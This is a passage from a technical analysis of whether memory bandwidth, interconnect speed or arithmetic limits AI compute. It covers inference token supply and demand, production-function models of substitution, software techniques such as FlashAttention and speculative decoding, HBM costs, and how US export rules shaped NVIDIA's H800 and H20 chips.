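The estimate of OpenAI's total compute is firmer than that of its split between inference and other uses, which relies on reported figures. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents (90% interval: 1.25 to 2.19 million), using chip specifications and assumptions about which chips OpenAI rents. The total also seems to leave out OpenAI models that Microsoft runs for its own cloud customers, which Epoch AI thinks could add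 about 25%. Since all of that is inference, including it would raise inference's share of compute from a half to about 60%.

This division doesn't separate compute-bound from memory-bound work. Reinforcement learning counts as research and development but consists largely of generation, while serving users includes prefill. Researchers also use finished models in their work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at public prices, has recently doubled about every month. H100-equivalents measure only peak arithmetic, so they don't show how much memory bandwidth each activity uses.

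### Demand for tokens and the capacity to supply them

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares the number of tokens the world's chips could generate with the number that people might want. The supply estimate covers 3.4 million NVIDIA Blackwell chips, about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It assumes that all of them run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, and that each user gets at least 35 tokens per second.

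The calculation uses the longer of arithmetic time and memory time, much like the roofline model, and corrects the result using 111 benchmark runs of a closely related model. In the best fit, the chips reach 65% of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, though the second figure also reflects delays in the links. Before this correction, the calculation overestimated the measured speeds fivefold on average.

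With 1,000 output tokens per request, the chips could generate about 20 billion output tokens per second at 8,000 input tokens per request, 6 billion at 25,000, and 500 million at 128,000. Epoch AI expects supply to grow about 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model and context length.

The demand estimate, 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second, is much rougher. It is the number of tokens the world's software engineers would use if everyone who already uses AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. The growth rate of about tenfold a year comes from total tokens processed by Google and by all providers. Those totals mix input with output and small models with large ones, so they don't measure demand for a model of fixed size.

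If both growth rates held, the ratio of demand to supply would grow by a factor of about 2.9 a year. For requests with 128,000 input tokens, the high demand estimate already exceeds supply. For requests with 8,000 input tokens, demand would match supply in about a year and a half on the high estimate and in more than four years on the low one. This analysis appeared in a series that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as informal and as representing its authors' own views.

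The analysis also suggests that compute will limit supply in the long run, because memory bandwidth is growing faster, at 4.1-fold a year. But Epoch AI's growth rates for the two use different measures, as explained earlier. Measured the same way, compute and bandwidth have grown at about the same rate, so a token shortage alone would not be enough to show which was scarce.

### How far memory bandwidth limits capability

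The case for memory bandwidth as the limit is strongest for a single long chain of thought. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a developer can't divide the chain among more chips. At 152 tokens per second, the top speed that Erdil calculated for Llama 3 70B on H100s, a chain of 96,000 tokens takes more than ten minutes, and at 35 tokens per second it takes 46 minutes. Even here, delays in the links between chips also limit speed.

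Extra chips can do little to speed up the rollout in reinforcement learning. When Zhu, Jin and colleagues increased the number of GPUs for the rollout from 16 to 24, the rollout took only 10.3% less time. Each GPU had fewer attempts to process but still had to read the same weights. They estimate that even with unlimited GPUs, the rollout would take 216 seconds, longer than the 164 seconds that 8 GPUs needed for the update. Some of that time presumably goes to running the agent's software tools, which faster memory in the AI chips wouldn't speed up.

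However, a developer can also spend tokens on many attempts at once. On AIME, o1's score rose from 74% with one attempt to 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer among 64, and to 93% when it used a trained scoring function to rank 1,000. On problems from a programming olympiad, a version of o1 scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem and 362 with 10,000, enough for a gold medal. This works best when the developer has a way to identify the good attempts. If OpenAI had chosen the 50 submissions at random, the score would have been only 156 instead of 213.

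Parallel attempts can share a batch, which uses memory bandwidth far more efficiently. In Gholipour and colleagues' measurements, each request ran half as fast in a batch of 256 as alone, so total output was 128 times as high. Long attempts benefit less because their caches are large. Lou, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *Prorsa* that for agents with long contexts, the space for caches limits how many attempts the chips can process together.

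Agents also do a lot of prefill. In Gao, Zhao and colleagues' *ROSE* (2026), input made up 77% to 86% of the tokens in two agent workloads. Adding GPUs shortened one rollout from 607 to 435 seconds, and Gao and colleagues argue that extra chips help agents more than single-answer reasoning because so many of an agent's tokens are input. But prefill's share of the time can be much smaller than its share of the tokens. In a rollout that Zhu, Jin and colleagues examined, prefill handled 97% of the tokens in 26% of the time, so each output token took about 80 times as long as an input token.

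In Epoch AI's supply model, the number of users at which a rack becomes compute-bound depends heavily on how much input the chips have to process afresh. Before corrections for real-world efficiency, a rack of 72 chips reaches that point at about 870 users when requests have 8,000 input tokens. Two thirds of the arithmetic is prefill, the processing of input. If nine tenths of the input were already cached, as can happen when an agent returns to the same conversation, the threshold would rise to roughly 8,700 users. The model treats every request as a single turn, so it probably overstates how often arithmetic limits agents.

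Reasoning models still depend on pretraining, which is mostly compute-bound, and better models can need far fewer tokens. The number of tokens needed for the same maths score fell almost ninefold in the eight months between o4-mini and GPT-5.2. The world's total memory bandwidth, growing 4.1-fold a year, would have increased only about 2.6-fold in that time. OpenAI has not disclosed how much of the saving came from additional training compute and how much from better methods.

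## When the slowest-improving component sets the pace

A chip's arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and interconnect speed have improved at very different rates. The slowest-improving component matters less if gains in the others can make up for it. If they can't, it eventually sets the pace for the hardware as a whole, and a forecast based on arithmetic will be much too high.

### Fixed proportions

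Suppose that each token takes a operations, b bytes of memory traffic and c bytes of traffic between chips. A system that can do A operations per second and move B bytes per second from memory and L bytes per second over its links then produces

tokens per second = the smallest of A/a, B/b and L/c

Economists call this a Leontief production function, after Wassily Leontief. With only arithmetic and memory, it is the roofline model in different notation.

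The slowest-improving component sets the pace only if the amounts needed per token stay the same and that component is already the bottleneck. The large training multiplication described earlier does 1,370 FLOP per byte, so an H100 has 4.6 times the memory bandwidth that the multiplication needs. At the growth rates that Gholami and colleagues found, 3.0-fold every two years for arithmetic and 1.6-fold for memory bandwidth, it would remain compute-bound for almost five years. After ten years it would run 49 times as fast, compared with about 10 times for decode that was memory-bound from the start.

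### Amdahl's law

The rule above assumes that the chip calculates and moves data at the same time. If it has to alternate between the two, the times add up. Amdahl's law, which goes back to a 1967 argument by the computer architect Gene Amdahl about parallel computers, covers this case. If a task spends a fraction p of its time on arithmetic, and arithmetic becomes s times as fast, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

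If arithmetic takes half of a task's running time, a tenfold speedup in arithmetic makes the whole task only 1.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast arithmetic would only double the task's speed.

### The constant-elasticity function

Economists use a more general formula for cases between no substitution and easy substitution:

output = (w × A^r + (1 − w) × B^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here A and B are arithmetic and bandwidth relative to their starting levels, and w is the weight of arithmetic. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs when the rate at which one can replace the other changes by 1% and output stays constant.

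The formula reduces to the fixed-proportions rule at an elasticity of zero and to Amdahl's law at one half, where w is the share of time initially spent on arithmetic. At an elasticity of one, output is a weighted geometric mean of the two inputs. The table applies the formula, with equal weights, to ten years in which one input grows 3.0-fold every two years and the other grows 1.6-fold.

| Assumption | Output after ten years | Average growth per year |
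|---|---|---|
| Only arithmetic matters | 243 times | 73% |
| Elasticity of 1 | 50 times | 48% |
| Elasticity of 1/2 | 20 times | 35% |
| Elasticity of 0 | 10 times | 26% |

The weights and units are illustrative. With an elasticity of one half, growth would be 76-fold if arithmetic took 90% of the time at the start, and 12-fold if it took 10%. Setting both inputs to one at the start assumes that neither is in surplus. Adding links as a third input that grows 1.4-fold every two years, with equal weights on all three, lowers the last three results to about 24, 11 and 5.

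When the elasticity is below one, growth also slows over time. At one half, output grows 2.1-fold in the first two years but only 1.7-fold in the last two, although arithmetic and bandwidth both grow steadily. With equal weights, output at this elasticity can never exceed twice the growth in bandwidth, or 21-fold after ten years, however fast arithmetic becomes. Output has no such ceiling when the elasticity is one or more.

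For a given program on a given chip, the elasticity lies roughly between zero, if data transfer and arithmetic overlap perfectly, and one half, if they alternate. Getting above that range requires changing the chip, changing the program or buying more chips, and critics of the memory-wall argument can point to all three.

### Designing chips with a different mix

A finished chip has a fixed ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth, but designers can choose a different one for the next chip. Gholami and colleagues note that designers could give up some peak arithmetic for a better balance. Substituting between arithmetic and bandwidth should therefore be easier over several years than over a few months.

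Recent chips provide some support for this. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), 16-bit arithmetic throughput grew about sevenfold from NVIDIA's A100 to its B200, and memory bandwidth grew about fourfold. The gap between them widened by a factor of 1.75 in about four and a half years, compared with about fourfold at the long-run rates. Two chips are too few to establish a trend, but the figures are what one would expect if NVIDIA had responded to the demand for bandwidth.

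Designers can fit only a limited number of HBM stacks because the stacks have to sit along the edge of the processor. Ma and Patterson list four stacks on NVIDIA's V100, five on the H100 and eight on its Blackwell chips, which have more edge because they include a second piece of silicon.

Groq and Cerebras avoided HBM by relying on on-chip memory, which is fast but small. A Groq chip holds only hundreds of megabytes, so a model with 70 GB of weights needs hundreds of chips, which have to communicate with each other. Ma and Patterson report that language models soon outgrew the on-chip memory and that both companies later had to add external DRAM. Kung's rule also implies that using on-chip memory to make up for slow main memory quickly becomes expensive.

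### Trading arithmetic for memory traffic

Programmers can also reduce the memory traffic a model needs. At the long-run rates, the gap between arithmetic and bandwidth widens almost 1.9-fold every two years. A fourfold cut in traffic therefore offsets a little over four years of this widening, and a ninefold cut offsets about seven.

FlashAttention reduces main-memory traffic during training and prefill. Attention calculates a score for every pair of tokens, so an input of N tokens produces an N × N matrix. Standard software writes this matrix to main memory, reads it back to convert the scores into proportions, writes the result and reads it again. FlashAttention instead processes the matrix in blocks that fit into on-chip memory. For each token it keeps a running maximum and a running sum, which let it combine the blocks into the exact result. Training uses the matrix twice, and FlashAttention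 recalculates it the second time instead of storing it.

In *FlashAttention*, Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of doing more arithmetic to reduce memory traffic in attention, using a medium-sized GPT-2 model on an A100. Arithmetic rose by 13%, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 GB and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. Attention is only part of the work, so the speedup for training as a whole was smaller. GPT-2 trained up to three times as fast, and BERT-large trained 15% faster than the previous record. According to Gholami and colleagues, a related method that recalculates other intermediate results during training can reduce the memory needed up to fivefold for 20% more arithmetic.

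But this exchange has a limit, because FlashAttention's traffic still grows with the square of the input length, as *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) points out. The traffic is proportional to N²d²/M, where N is the input length, d is the length of the vectors in each attention head and M is the size of the on-chip memory. Dao and colleagues proved that no exact method can do fundamentally better for all sizes of on-chip memory. FlashAttention saves little traffic in decode, because a single new token produces only one row of scores and the chip has to read the KV cache anyway.

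**Smaller caches.** For decode, developers have made the cache itself smaller. In the original design, each query head has its own keys and values. Shazeer proposed in 2019 that all query heads share one set, and grouped-query attention is a compromise in which several groups each share one. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, compared the three designs on T5-XXL, an older Google language model:

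| Design | Time per sample | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values for each head | 1.51 s | 47.2 |
| Eight groups | 0.28 s | 47.1 |
| One set for all heads | 0.24 s | 46.6 |

Sharing among groups gave most of the speedup with almost no loss of quality. Using a single set reduced quality more for little extra speed, and Ainslie and colleagues found that it could make training unstable.

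Developers can't repeat the saving from grouped-query attention in Llama 3 70B, which already uses it with eight query heads per group. Without it, each user in the earlier example with 32,768 tokens of context would need 86 GB of cache instead of 10.7 GB.

DeepSeek's latent attention shrinks the cache further by storing one short compressed vector per token in each layer, from which the model can derive the keys and values for all heads. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports a cache of 70 KB per token, compared with 328 KB for Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 KB for Llama 3.1 405B, which both use grouped-query attention. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the quality as comparable to that of the original design. If a 70-billion-weight model could work with a cache this small, the decode step for 50 users would take at least 6.9 milliseconds instead of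 22.6, ignoring the extra arithmetic that latent attention requires. That arithmetic can make attention compute-bound at long contexts, which limits how much the method can help.

Quantising weights and caches from 16 bits to 4 cuts traffic fourfold. Gholami and colleagues consider it relatively easy to run models at 4 bits with little loss of accuracy, but much harder to go lower.

**Speculative decoding.** When the large model checks a small model's draft, it reads its weights and cache only once for all the drafted tokens. It accepts or rejects each token by comparing the probabilities that the two models give it, and replaces the first one it rejects. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, proved that the output follows exactly the same distribution as the large model's own. If each of k drafted tokens has the same independent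 chance α of acceptance, then on average

tokens per pass = (1 − α^(k+1)) / (1 − α)

If each drafted token has an 80% chance of being accepted, drafting five tokens yields an average of 3.7 tokens per pass. The large model does 63% more arithmetic per token than usual, because its work on rejected tokens is wasted. Drafting 20 tokens yields an average of 5.0 tokens per pass but takes 4.2 times the usual arithmetic per token, and longer drafts can't raise the average above five.

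Even ignoring the draft model's overhead, these formulas imply an elasticity of substitution between arithmetic and memory traffic well below one: about 0.4 when the draft grows from two to five tokens, and 0.35 from five to eleven. Speculative decoding is therefore a very good way to trade extra arithmetic for less memory traffic at first, but the trade gets worse quickly as the draft grows.

Checking several tokens at a time also requires idle arithmetic units. In the example with 50 users and long contexts, checking six at a time would increase the arithmetic per step from 0.7 to 4.3 milliseconds, still far less than the 22.6 milliseconds the chips spend reading memory. For 1,000 users with short contexts, the chips are already compute-bound, and doing the same would cut total output by more than a third.

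In practice, Leviathan and colleagues made T5-XXL two to three times as fast. In *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (2026), Zhou, Nie and colleagues combined the best features of several draft models. Qwen3-8B then produced 4.7 tokens per pass but ran only 3.3 times as fast, because drafting and checking also take time. Enlarging the draft model from five layers to seven increased the number of accepted tokens but reduced speed. Results also depend on the text. With a smaller Qwen3 model, one method averaged 5.5 tokens per pass on the more predictable half of the tests and 3.3 on the other half.

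Sharing keys and values among eight heads, going from 16 to 4 bits and tripling the tokens per pass would together reduce cache traffic per token almost a hundredfold, because the savings multiply. That is enough to make up for about 15 years of divergence, which is a strong argument against simply extrapolating the memory wall. But leading open models already use several of these techniques, so anyone who expects software to keep closing the gap has to assume that researchers will find new ones that save about as much.

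### Buying more chips

A buyer who can't get better chips can buy more of the existing ones. Each chip adds arithmetic and bandwidth in the same proportion, so total output can keep growing even if the elasticity is zero. In Epoch AI's data, higher spending accounts for most of the recent growth in total capacity.

Adding chips works well for serving more users or making many attempts at a problem in parallel. It doesn't make a memory-bound token cheaper, because the buyer pays for the bandwidth of every extra chip. It also does little to speed up a single sequence.

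Zhao and colleagues calculate how much the network limits DeepSeek-V3's speed if each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time. In each layer, every token is sent to nine experts and back. A token is represented by about 7,000 numbers, each taking up one byte on the way out and two on the way back, for a total of about 6 MB of traffic per chip. Sending this over a 50 GB/s network takes 121 microseconds. Each chip alternates between two such batches, which doubles the time per layer, so generating a token takes at least 14.8 milliseconds across the model's 61 layers. Each user therefore gets at most 67 tokens per second, even if the arithmetic takes no extra time.

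Handling fewer tokens per chip would shorten the transfers but raise the cost per token. Zhao and colleagues conclude that increasing speed through hardware alone is prohibitively expensive. With links of 900 GB/s, as in NVIDIA's 72-chip racks, the same calculation gives about 1,200 tokens per second. Nobody has confirmed this figure in practice, and it leaves out latency. Each transfer would take 6.7 microseconds, about the minimum delay Erdil assumes for an exchange between H100s, so latency would become the next limit.

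### Memory's share of chip costs

If memory is hard to replace and improves more slowly than arithmetic, chip makers will probably spend a growing share of their money on it. Epoch AI estimates what NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon spent on the components of their AI chips. The ranges for memory reflect uncertainty about its own cost.

| Component | First quarter of 2024 | Fourth quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
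| Memory (HBM) | 52% (48% to 56%) | 63% (60% to 67%) |
| Processor silicon | 14% | 13% |
| Advanced packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Other parts | 15% | 10% |

If memory's cost were at one extreme of its range and the other components' costs were at the opposite extreme, memory's share could have been from 42% to 62% in 2024 and from 54% to 73% in 2025. The ranges overlap, but an error in the assumed price of memory would probably shift both quarters' shares in the same direction, so the increase is more certain than the share in either quarter.

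If the price of memory relative to other components rises by a factor of r, a constant-elasticity function implies that spending on memory relative to them changes by a factor of r^(1 − σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution. Ma and Patterson report that HBM's price per gigabyte rose 35% from 2023 to 2025. If the prices of other components had stayed the same, this would have raised memory's share from 52% to 59% at an elasticity of zero, to 56% at one half, and not at all at one. Even with fixed proportions, the higher price can't explain the whole increase, so chips must also have come to contain more memory relative to their other parts.

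Fixed proportions can explain that too, because as a given amount of silicon does more arithmetic, it needs more memory beside it. The B200, for example, kept almost the same ratio of bandwidth to arithmetic as the H100. But not all of the extra spending bought bandwidth. In Epoch AI's data, NVIDIA's B300 has 288 GB of memory and the B200 has 192 GB, with the same bandwidth. A designer who pays for more HBM may be short of capacity instead of bandwidth.

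There is also good evidence that HBM is in short supply. Epoch AI estimates that the four companies used roughly two thirds of the world's HBM in 2024 and 97% in the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes all three major suppliers as effectively sold out, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at one of them, SK Hynix. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

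But the cost shares are a poor measure of scarcity. Around the start of 2025, the same four companies used almost all of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity, yet packaging's share of their costs fell over the two years. This is possible because Epoch AI multiplies quantities by fixed prices for each type of packaging and, it appears, for each generation of HBM. Its estimates therefore leave out any increase in the price of the same product during a shortage. The rise from 52% to 63% mainly reflects more memory per chip and a shift to newer HBM.

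Stockpiling accounts for part of memory's share. On Epoch AI's central assumptions, about $1 billion of the HBM counted in the last quarter of 2025 went into NVIDIA's raw-material reserves. Without that $1 billion, memory's share would have been about 61%.

Both explanations are probably partly right. A memory shortage can hold up chip production only if designers can't easily do without the memory, so the bottleneck is evidence that elasticity is low in the short run. It is weak evidence about the long run, when designers can change their chips and suppliers can build factories. Memory per chip rose while memory prices were rising, so demand must have grown as well, perhaps because of longer contexts and reasoning models.

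Separating these effects requires quarterly contract prices for the same generation of HBM and the suppliers' production costs. Prices far above cost would suggest a supply shortage, in which case memory's share should fall once new factories open. A share that stayed high after margins returned to normal would be better evidence of lasting complementarity. One would also need to track memory capacity and bandwidth separately, each per unit of arithmetic. The surge in memory prices in 2026 offers a test, because if substitution is easy, chips designed after it should have less memory for the same arithmetic. The results will take a few years.

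## Export-control chips: what happens when one attribute is cut

US export rules have created an unintended test of how well one hardware attribute can make up for another. Since October 2022, the United States has used technical specifications to determine which advanced AI chips to restrict from sale to China. NVIDIA responded with chips that met the limits by lowering one important specification and leaving most of the others unchanged. The H800 had slower links between chips than the H100, and the H20 had much lower arithmetic throughput.

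| Chip | Dense 16-bit arithmetic | Memory bandwidth | Memory capacity | NVLink | Machine balance (FLOP per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 TFLOP/s | 3.35 TB/s | 80 GB | 900 GB/s | 295 |
| H800 | 989 TFLOP/s | 3.35 TB/s | 80 GB | 400 GB/s | 295 |
| H20 | 148 TFLOP/s | 4.0 TB/s | 96 GB | 900 GB/s | 37 |

According to Zhao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek, the H800 differs from the H100 in its NVLink bandwidth and its 64-bit arithmetic, which language models don't use. The H20 figures are the ones the trade press usually quotes, and they are less certain than the H100 figures, which come from NVIDIA's product page.

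### The 2022 rule and the H800

The first rule, from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), covered a chip only if it met two thresholds. Its trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, had to come to at least 4,800, which a chip with 300 TFLOP/s at 16 bits reaches. It also needed a transfer rate of at least 600 GB/s over all its inputs and outputs, counting both directions. The rule explicitly excluded traffic to volatile memory, which includes HBM, so memory bandwidth did not affect whether a chip was covered.

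The H100 scores about 15,800 on the arithmetic measure, and its NVLink and PCIe connections total 1,028 GB/s. The H800 has the same arithmetic score, but its connections total only 528 GB/s. The rule covered only chips that met both its arithmetic and bandwidth conditions, so NVIDIA could avoid it by reducing either attribute. Such a rule makes sense if the main worry is supercomputers, where fast chips are of little use unless thousands of them can work together.

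### Training DeepSeek-V3 with slower links

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The H800's slower NVLink mainly hurts tensor parallelism, which splits each weight matrix across several chips. By the earlier formula, each chip's block of weights must be at least about 6,600 numbers on a side to keep an H800 from waiting for NVLink, compared with 2,900 for an H100. Developers can therefore split a given matrix across only about a fifth as many H800s.

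DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training. It divided the layers into 16 pipeline stages and spread the experts in each layer over 64 chips in eight servers. Much of the traffic therefore crossed the network between servers, which is rated at 50 GB/s per chip but delivers about 40 GB/s in practice. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* estimates that communication would have taken about as long as computation if the chips had not done both at once.

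DeepSeek dealt with this partly by changing the model. If a token's eight experts were on eight different servers, the network would carry eight copies of the token, so DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers. The network carries one copy to each server, and NVLink passes it on to the chips that hold the experts.

This mattered because, by a rough estimate, a chip can exchange a token's data with four servers while it does the arithmetic, but not with eight. In each layer, sending a token to four servers and returning the results takes about 2.2 microseconds of a chip's network time, and eight servers would take 4.3. At the speed DeepSeek's chips achieved, the arithmetic for one token in one layer takes just under 3 microseconds in the forward pass.

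The chips also had to calculate and exchange data at the same time. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, pairs one piece of the batch on its way forward through the model with another on its way back, so the chip can calculate for one while it exchanges data for the other. Nearly all of the communication overlapped with calculation, but it occupied up to 20 of each chip's 132 processor blocks, which left about 15% less of the chip for calculation. DeepSeek also sent tokens out as 8-bit numbers, which halved the outgoing traffic.

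Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days, and the whole official run took 2.788 million GPU-hours. Zhao and colleagues report 43.7% utilisation of peak 16-bit arithmetic, or 38.9% excluding the half of the attention calculation that the model doesn't need. Meta reported 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B on H100s with full-speed links.

This comparison overstates the H800's utilisation because the reported percentages use the chip's 16-bit peak. DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplication with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high. Utilisation was only about 20% of the 8-bit peak. On the other hand, DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts model needed more communication than a dense model like Meta's. The two runs differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the slower NVLink.

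Much of DeepSeek's engineering also dealt with a limit that the export rule did not create. Standard H100 servers have the same 50 GB/s of network bandwidth per chip, so H100 users who spread experts across servers face the same problem. They have more room to solve it because their NVLink is nine times as fast as the network, compared with four times on DeepSeek's chips. Latent attention, DeepSeek's method for shrinking the KV cache, addresses memory traffic during decode, which the slower links did not affect.

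### The 2023 rule and the H20

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped link speed as a criterion for controlling chips. Under its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), arithmetic performance alone could put a chip under control, which ended unlicensed sales of the H800 to China. The law firm Hughes Hubbard, in *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*, explains that a chip is restricted if it exceeds either the old arithmetic threshold or a new limit on performance density, the amount of arithmetic per unit of chip area. Another law firm, Baker McKenzie, says the density limit is meant to stop buyers from matching one restricted chip with a larger number of smaller ones. Dropping link speed implied that slow links were not much of an obstacle, since buyers could work around them.

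NVIDIA responded with the H20, which scores about 2,400 on the arithmetic measure, half the main threshold, but matches the H100's full NVLink speed and has faster memory. The table gives roofline estimates, not measurements, for eight-chip servers. The workloads are the earlier Llama 3 70B examples with 8-bit weights, and the times exclude communication.

| Workload | Eight H100s | Eight H20s |
|---|---|---|
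| One decode step, 50 users with 32,768 tokens each | 22.6 ms | 19.0 ms |
| One decode step, 1,000 users with 512 tokens each | 8.9 ms | 60 ms |
| Prefill of a 32,768-token input | 0.38 s | 2.5 s |

The H20 should decode long contexts about 19% faster than the H100, and its larger memory has room for about 65 long-context users instead of 53. For prefill, and for large batches with short contexts, the H20 should be 6.7 times slower. With very short contexts, decode becomes compute-bound at about 37 users on H20s and about 295 on H100s, so an operator gains much less from a large batch on H20s.

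Training is compute-bound, so the H20 does badly at it too. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took 54 days; at the same utilisation, 2,048 H20s would have needed about a year. The H20's faster links and memory might raise utilisation, but even at 100% of the chip's 16-bit peak, the run would have taken about five months.

Speeds measured on DeepSeek's own service give a rough check. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that each of DeepSeek's H800s processed 4,026 new input tokens per second in prefill, or generated 1,850 tokens per second in decode. V3 uses 37 billion weights per token, so these speeds require about 298 TFLOP/s in prefill and 137 TFLOP/s in decode, not counting attention. The H20's 8-bit peak is about 296 TFLOP/s. An H20 therefore couldn't match the H800 in prefill even at its peak, but in decode it would need a little under half of that peak.

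Attention makes the H20 look worse for V3. V3's published dimensions imply that its latent attention does about 240 operations for each byte of cache it reads, far above the H20's machine balance of 37. The figure for Llama 3 70B is 8. Latent attention reduces memory traffic by doing more arithmetic, which works well on an H800 but poorly on the H20, because the H20 has plenty of bandwidth and little arithmetic capacity.

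Any count of China's computing power depends on the metric used. A million H20s are equivalent to 150,000 H100s in arithmetic throughput, but to 1.2 million in memory bandwidth.

### Memory bandwidth enters the rules

The rules began to cover memory in December 2024, when the bureau restricted HBM sold as a separate component and defined it by bandwidth per unit of area. This made it harder for Chinese companies to build their own AI chips, but it did not stop sales of the H20, whose HBM was already attached to a processor.

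In April 2025 the government closed this gap. NVIDIA disclosed that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. For the first time, the controls could cover a chip regardless of its arithmetic performance. The government again cited the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer, so it is only a guess that officials were thinking of decode. Fortune (2025) reported that the requirement also covered AMD's MI308, and that in July the government signalled it might allow H20 sales as part of a trade truce.

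The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then relaxed the policy for stronger chips. Since January 2026, exporters can get a case-by-case review, instead of a presumption of denial, for chips that score below 21,000 on the arithmetic measure and have less than 6,500 GB/s of total memory bandwidth. NVIDIA's H200 qualifies, with a score of about 15,800 and bandwidth of about 4,800 GB/s. The B200 exceeds both limits.

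This rule requires a chip to stay below both limits, so a designer can't trade one attribute for the other, as the 2022 rule allowed. It also counts bandwidth to any DRAM, wherever it is located, unless that traffic already counts as interconnect. A chip at both limits would have 1.3 times the H100's arithmetic throughput and 1.9 times its memory bandwidth, so the rule leaves more room for improvement in decode than in training.

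The rule still limits export quantities by arithmetic performance. For each product, the total performance of the chips a company exports to China under the rule, measured in operations, may not exceed half that of the chips it has shipped to US customers. Exporters must report link speed and memory capacity, and independent laboratories check both, but the rule doesn't limit either.

### What the two chips show about substitution

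The H20's speed at long contexts is weak evidence that memory bandwidth can replace arithmetic. In the example with 50 users, the H100s' arithmetic units were idle 97% of the time, so removing 85% of the arithmetic capacity doesn't reduce speed. We would expect this if arithmetic and bandwidth were needed in fixed proportions. Where arithmetic was the limit, the H20 loses speed in proportion to the cut, and its extra bandwidth recovers none of that speed. A buyer can make up for the loss by buying 6.7 times as many chips.

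The H800 is better evidence of substitution. DeepSeek changed which experts a token could use, how the chips scheduled their work and how many bits they sent, and it trained a strong model despite the slower links. Any elasticity estimated from this case applies over the time it takes to design a new model. DeepSeek made up for the missing bandwidth largely with engineering effort, which GPU-hours don't include. Much of that effort doesn't have to be repeated, because DeepSeek has published its communication software for others to use.

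The test was also small, since DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than 1% of the estimate for Grok 4. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster at just over 2,000. The run therefore provides little evidence of how H800s would perform in the largest training runs, where each chip does less work between exchanges. The limit on cluster size also suggests that the controls restricted the number of chips DeepSeek could get, as well as their speed.

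DeepSeek reported all of these training figures itself, but they are at least consistent with each other. At its stated throughput of 273 billion tokens a day, training on 14.8 trillion tokens would take almost exactly the stated GPU-hours. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general scaling formulas to predict about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. This makes the figure for the final run plausible, but it can't show what hardware DeepSeek used for its earlier research and test runs, which the reported total leaves out.

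Another complication is that Chinese companies could keep using chips they had bought before a rule changed. DeepSeek released V3 more than a year after the 2023 rule covered the H800, but it could still use the chips it already had. NVIDIA (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales for the quarter in which the licence requirement arrived. *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules* (heise online) suggests that demand for DeepSeek's models and the expectation of new restrictions had pushed up orders. Smuggled chips and chips rented abroad would make the effect of the controls even harder to judge, because a developer that could also use unrestricted H100s would not have had to rely on the weaker chips.

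## Measures of hardware other than FLOP/s

One can compare computers by how fast they do a representative task rather than by their peak FLOP/s. Supercomputer users have done this for decades, and companies that run AI models now do it too. The choice of task can change both the ranking of machines and the apparent rate of progress.

| Measure | What it counts | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Linpack | 64-bit FLOP/s achieved | Solving equations with a dense matrix |
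| HPCG | 64-bit FLOP/s achieved | Solving equations with a matrix that is almost all zeros |
| Traversed edges per second (TEPS) | Connections followed per second | Searching a very large network |
| Inference Performance Index | Requests a chip could serve at once (modelled) | An AI agent with a very long context |
| AA-AgentPerf | Agents a system serves at once (measured) | Replayed coding sessions |

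### Linpack and HPCG

The TOP500 list has ranked the world's supercomputers by their Linpack speed since 1993. Linpack solves a large, dense system of linear equations, so it uses each number many times after fetching it, as training a language model does. Leading machines reach well over half of their peak speed on it.

In 2013, Jack Dongarra, one of Linpack's creators, and Michael Heroux proposed a second benchmark, HPCG, because many scientific programs no longer resembled Linpack. In HPCG, each row of the matrix has at most 27 nonzero entries. For each of these, the computer typically reads 12 bytes (the number and its position) and does one multiplication and one addition. The intensity is therefore about 1/6 FLOP per byte, lower than in single-user decode.

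The table shows results from the lists of November 2025, in thousands of TFLOP/s (PFLOP/s).

| Machine | Peak | Linpack | HPCG | HPCG as share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan (US) | 2,821 | 1,809 | 17.4 | 0.6% |
| Frontier (US) | 2,056 | 1,353 | 14.1 | 0.7% |
| Aurora (US) | 1,980 | 1,012 | 5.6 | 0.3% |
| Fugaku (Japan) | 537 | 442 | 16.0 | 3.0% |

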